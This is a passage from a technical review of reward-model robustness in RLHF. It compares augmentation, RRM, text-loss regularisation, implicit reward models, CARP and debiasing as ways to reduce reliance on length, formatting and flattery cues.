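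A few hundred pairs may be enough, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold text. But the added pairs need careful labels, because they can teach the model to prefer shorter responses. In the 1,000 pairs about lead, the longer response won 650 times. Suppose a developer adds 300 pairs, each made of a response and a padded copy, and always marks the shorter version as preferred. The longer response now wins exactly half of the 1,300 pairs. Yet a linear reward model with a perfect measure of correctness among its features would learn a weight of $-1.03$ for length, and would give the shorter of two equally correct responses a 74% chance of winning.

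Aiming for a predictivity of 50% is a mistake, because length had no effect to cancel out in the original pairs once correctness was known. If the developer marks the longer version as preferred in half of the added pairs, or treats every added pair as a tie, the weight on length stays at zero. One-sided augmentation could produce the kind of penalty for padding that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models, although nobody has traced the penalty to it.

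A method called RRM adds training examples, including ties, to weaken the influence of artifacts, which are properties that depend on the response alone and not on the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reproduced RRM on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 70,000 preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss does not handle ties, so for tied pairs they penalised the squared difference between the two scores. With a linear head, this pushes the weight on whatever distinguishes the two responses towards zero.

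RRM raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 72.5% to 75.5% for the smaller model and from 83.2% to 85.9% for the larger one. Reasoning accuracy rose by 13 and 9 points, but safety accuracy fell by 14 and 9, possibly because refusals read much the same whatever the request, so a method that discounts everything independent of the prompt may also discount refusals. The drop may also come partly from adapting RRM, which was designed for a different type of reward model.

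These accuracies don't measure how much the models still relied on length or formatting. A better test of the hypothesis would be to add the same number of balanced pairs for each cue and measure the remaining excess reliance. If Lovering and colleagues' results hold for reward models, the cues that are easiest to extract from the base model should need the most pairs.

### Keeping the language-modelling head

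Instead of changing the data, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to limit feature distortion, the damage that fine-tuning can do to useful pretrained features. They keep the layer that predicts the next token and attach the reward head beside it, so that both use the same hidden states. The model then trains on a combined loss:

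$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_c \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y_c \mid x)$ is the language-modelling head's probability for the chosen response, $\alpha$ is usually 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. For a response of normal length, $\log \pi$ is far below zero and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is close to $-\beta \log \pi$, so the extra term is almost the same as ordinary language-model training on the chosen responses, with a small weight. Yang and colleagues also tried two terms that compare the chosen and rejected responses, but this simpler version was the most reliable.

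They motivate it with an adversarial problem, in which the reward model must fit the preference data while a chatbot tries to exploit it:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi J(\theta, \pi) \Big\}$$

$J$ is the chatbot's expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. There is a known formula for the chatbot that maximises $J$ for a given reward, and substituting it produces text-generation terms like the one above. In that derivation, the reward determines the chatbot's probabilities. Yang and colleagues replace the chatbot with a separate head that shares only hidden states with the reward, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the final method is robust to exploitation.

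The table compares three ways of training a reward model on Gemma 2B. One of the three test sets comes from the same collection as the training pairs. The other two differ from that collection. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbots' answers.

| Training pairs | Method | Same collection | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
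| 8,000 | Frozen base | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen base | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen base | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
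| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 8,000 preference pairs, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than a frozen base on HHH-Alignment and about equally well on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of feature distortion. With 40,000 pairs or more, ordinary fine-tuning did better than the frozen base on every test, unlike in most of the image experiments. Distortion thus seems to outweigh the benefits of fine-tuning only when the preference dataset is small.

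Even with 400,000 pairs, the text loss still added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment. Fine-tuning may distort some features even when it helps overall, or training on the chosen responses may teach the model something extra. Comparing how well a probe predicts correctness from the hidden states of models trained with and without the text loss would help separate these explanations.

The method also improved larger models. It raised the RewardBench score of a reward model built on Mistral 7B from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 training pairs, and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000. A version built on Llama 3 8B scored 87.0%, compared with 84.7% for FsfairX, which has the same base and training data. FsfairX strongly favours bold text. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' formatting test on the regularised version would show whether the text loss reduces reliance on formatting or only raises accuracy.

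Yang and colleagues also used their reward models to choose the best of up to 405 responses. In place of human raters, a separate "gold" reward model labelled the 20,000 training pairs and scored the chosen responses. Among reward models built on Mistral 7B, the regularised one's choices reached an average gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one's. But the gold model was also built on Mistral 7B. If reward models inherit errors from their base model, the gold model would tend not to penalise any that the text loss had helped to preserve. The regularised model's advantage was smaller when the reward models were built on Gemma 2B, which fits this concern, though model size could also explain it.

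### Preserving features may preserve biases

To predict text, a model has to keep track of length, formatting and tone as well as meaning. A loss that preserves the model's ability to generate text therefore would not obviously favour the features a reward model should use.

Christian and colleagues raise this concern about the difference in values that reward models inherit from Gemma and Llama. They tested reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained with the text loss on 632,000 pairs and then with the ordinary loss on the Skywork collection. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was still large, although Christian and colleagues had reduced it with far fewer pairs in their own experiments using the ordinary loss.

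The earlier linear model of two reward models trained on the same pairs shows how regularisation could have this effect. There, the preference loss closes an initial gap $d_0$ in a feature's weight at a rate proportional to $q/4$, where $q$ is the share of pairs in which the feature differs. If a penalty of strength $\lambda$ also pulls each weight back towards its starting value, the gap settles at

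$$d_\infty = d_0\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + q/4}$$

More training doesn't reduce the remaining gap. With $\lambda = 0.0025$, a feature that differs in every pair keeps 1% of its initial gap, while a feature that differs in 1% of pairs keeps half. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't reduce the gap either, because $q$ is the proportion of pairs in which the feature differs. If this carries over to real models, regularisation would do most to preserve inherited preferences on subjects that the preference data rarely cover, such as love and freedom, and little to preserve a preference about length. The text loss acts on the hidden states and not directly on these weights, so the numbers are only illustrative.

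The comparison with Christian and colleagues' own reward models can't show that the text loss was responsible, because the two sets of models were trained on different data mixtures. The authors call the explanation conceivable but say it needs more targeted experiments. One such experiment would be to train reward models from both Gemma and Llama, with and without the text loss, on the same preference pairs. Measuring how much all four models rely on length and formatting would also show whether the text loss preserves these cues, which are central to the hypothesis.

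### Reading the reward from token probabilities

A reward model doesn't need a reward head. The log-ratio that served to compare Gemma with Llama can also be the score itself, with a language model $\pi$ in training and a fixed reference model:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Developers can train an implicit reward model on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and from the same language model as an ordinary reward model, yet it tends to generalise worse. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) present theory and experiments which suggest that it relies more heavily on superficial cues in the tokens. Implicit reward models often do worse than ordinary ones when the wording of responses shifts, and also on data like their training data.

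The simplest case, one-word answers with the hidden states held fixed, shows how this can happen. A language model scores each word $v$ as $u_v^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state after the prompt and $u_v$ is a vector belonging to that word. The gap in implicit reward between the chosen word $c$ and the rejected word $r$ is then

$$\beta\,(u_c - u_r)^\top h + \text{constant}$$

A training step changes only $u_c$ and $u_r$. Training a model to prefer "yes" to "no" therefore does not change its preference between "correct" and "incorrect".

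A reward head instead reads the hidden state after the answer. A training step adds a multiple of $h_c - h_r$ to the head's weights, which changes the score of a new answer in proportion to $h_{\text{new}}^\top(h_c - h_r)$. The score for "correct" rises if the base model represents that answer more like "yes" than like "no". In practice, training also changes the hidden states, so the contrast is smaller.

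Another explanation for the difference is that an implicit reward model must be able to generate a good answer to recognise one, which would be a handicap in tasks where checking is easier than generating. Razin and colleagues dispute this, arguing that such a model can verify an answer without being able to generate it.

Their comparison is close to what link 3 of the hypothesis requires. Both types of model are trained on the same preference data, so each cue is equally predictive for both, but one type relies more on token-level cues. This is good evidence that a reward model's reliance on a cue depends on more than the labels. However, the comparison varies how the model computes its score, not how easily a cue can be read from the base model.

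An explicit head may also make reward models more dependent on the base model. In the one-word example, the more similarly the base represents two answers, the more what the head learns from one carries over to the other. This helps when the base groups answers by meaning, but hurts if it represents confident answers and correct answers similarly.

### Rewarding responses that reflect the prompt

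Length, formatting and confident tone are visible in a response without the prompt. Lu and colleagues use this in CARP, a method that favours responses from which a small network can infer the prompt.

The network is a linear decoder. Its input $u$ is a sparse description of the response, which comes from a sparse autoencoder applied to Llama 3 8B. Its target $x$ is the same language model's hidden state for the prompt, and the alignment score is the squared error of the reconstruction:

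$$s = \|Lu + b - x\|^2$$

A lower score means the response carries more information about its prompt. Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. The four responses should have mostly the content the prompt calls for in common, while differences in style should average out.

In a test on 300 responses, the decoder gave the original a better score than a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. A decoder trained on 80,000 prompts with one response each did so 83.3% of the time, so training on several responses per prompt helped more than training on more prompts. The best decoder correctly distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones only 48.7% of the time, no better than guessing. The signal can therefore help against padding and flattery but can't replace the preference labels.

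The reward model trains with the signal added to the score gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k\,(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response has the higher reconstruction error, the added term is positive and the model can fit the label with a smaller reward margin over the rejected response; if it has the lower error, the margin must be larger. Lu and colleagues show that the ideal solution is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the reconstruction error. In principle, a developer could get the same result by training an ordinary reward model and subtracting $k$ times the error from its scores.

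CARP raised the 9-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, slightly above RRM's 85.9%. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 74.5% with CARP, better than with ordinary training but below RRM's 75.5%. CARP lowered accuracy on safety by 4 points for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger, less than RRM did. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ based on RewardBench results, so the gains may be somewhat inflated.

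The improvement also depends on ignoring the signal in some pairs. The decoder scores refusals as if they were off-topic, so the method ignores the signal when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold, which excludes about 7% of pairs. Raising the threshold enough to keep the signal on in nearly all pairs reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 66.8%, below the 72.5% of ordinary training.

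Lu and colleagues report some direct evidence of reduced reliance on shortcuts. They lengthened responses, then shortened the lengthened versions while trying to keep the content the same. After ordinary training, the larger reward model favoured one version about 75% of the time, whereas the CARP model split 48% to 52%. They present this as reduced length bias, but their labelling does not make clear whether the ordinary model favoured the longer or the shorter version. The CARP model also chose an on-topic response over one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of comparisons, against 50% for ordinary training.

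The theory behind CARP assumes that artifacts are independent of the prompt, but real cues often depend on it, since some questions call for a long answer or a list. Agreement with the user is a harder problem, because a response that repeats the user's mistaken suggestion may make the prompt easier to reconstruct. Lu and colleagues tested flattery, a different form of sycophancy, and acknowledge that the signal may favour on-topic but factually wrong responses.

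*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the representation itself. It splits the hidden state into a "causal" part, which is the reward head's only input, and a remainder. A second head is trained to predict the reward from the remainder, and training removes the information it would need to do so. This structure alone doesn't determine which features count as causal. If length predicts the reward, training removes length from the remainder, but nothing in the split keeps it out of the causal part.

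### When debiasing makes a cue easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov found that most of the debiasing methods they tried made models rely less on a bias but also made the bias easier to extract from their representations, as happened with word overlap in the debiased BERT model. These methods all use a weak model's predictions to make the main model learn more from examples that the bias doesn't explain.

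Compression, which is higher when a cue is easier to extract, was 1.9 for word overlap in pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.8 after the debiasing method that most improved accuracy on misleading pairs. A stronger setting of one method also made the cue easier to extract. Across methods, biased cues were generally easier to extract from the more robust models. The correlation was positive in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, the exception being negation words in one of the entailment datasets. However, each correlation covers only six to eight models, and on another dataset two debiased models became more robust without overlap becoming easier to extract.

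Debiasing may itself make a cue highly decodable, because a model has to detect a cue to correct for it. A reward model that subtracts points for padding needs to represent length at least as well as one that adds points for it.

Mendelson and Belinkov also probed nine other properties, including sentence length. Length was the only one easier to extract from BERT with random weights (compression of 3.0) than from pretrained BERT (2.2). So length is easy to extract without pretraining, at least in this architecture. A reward model might learn it quickly from any base model, which would make length a poor cue for detecting differences in what reward models inherit.

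For word overlap, the rise in compression from 3.2 to 4.8 means that the description length fell by a third. Lovering and colleagues' results suggest that if developers fine-tuned a debiased model again, for example on new preference data, it could come to rely on the cue again more readily than an ordinary model would. This would require the cue to predict the labels in the new data, and it might not happen if debiasing also made the target feature easier to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov did not fine-tune their models further, and the two papers measure description length differently, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning a debiased reward model and an ordinary one on the same new pairs, in which length predicts the label, and comparing how quickly each comes to rely on length.
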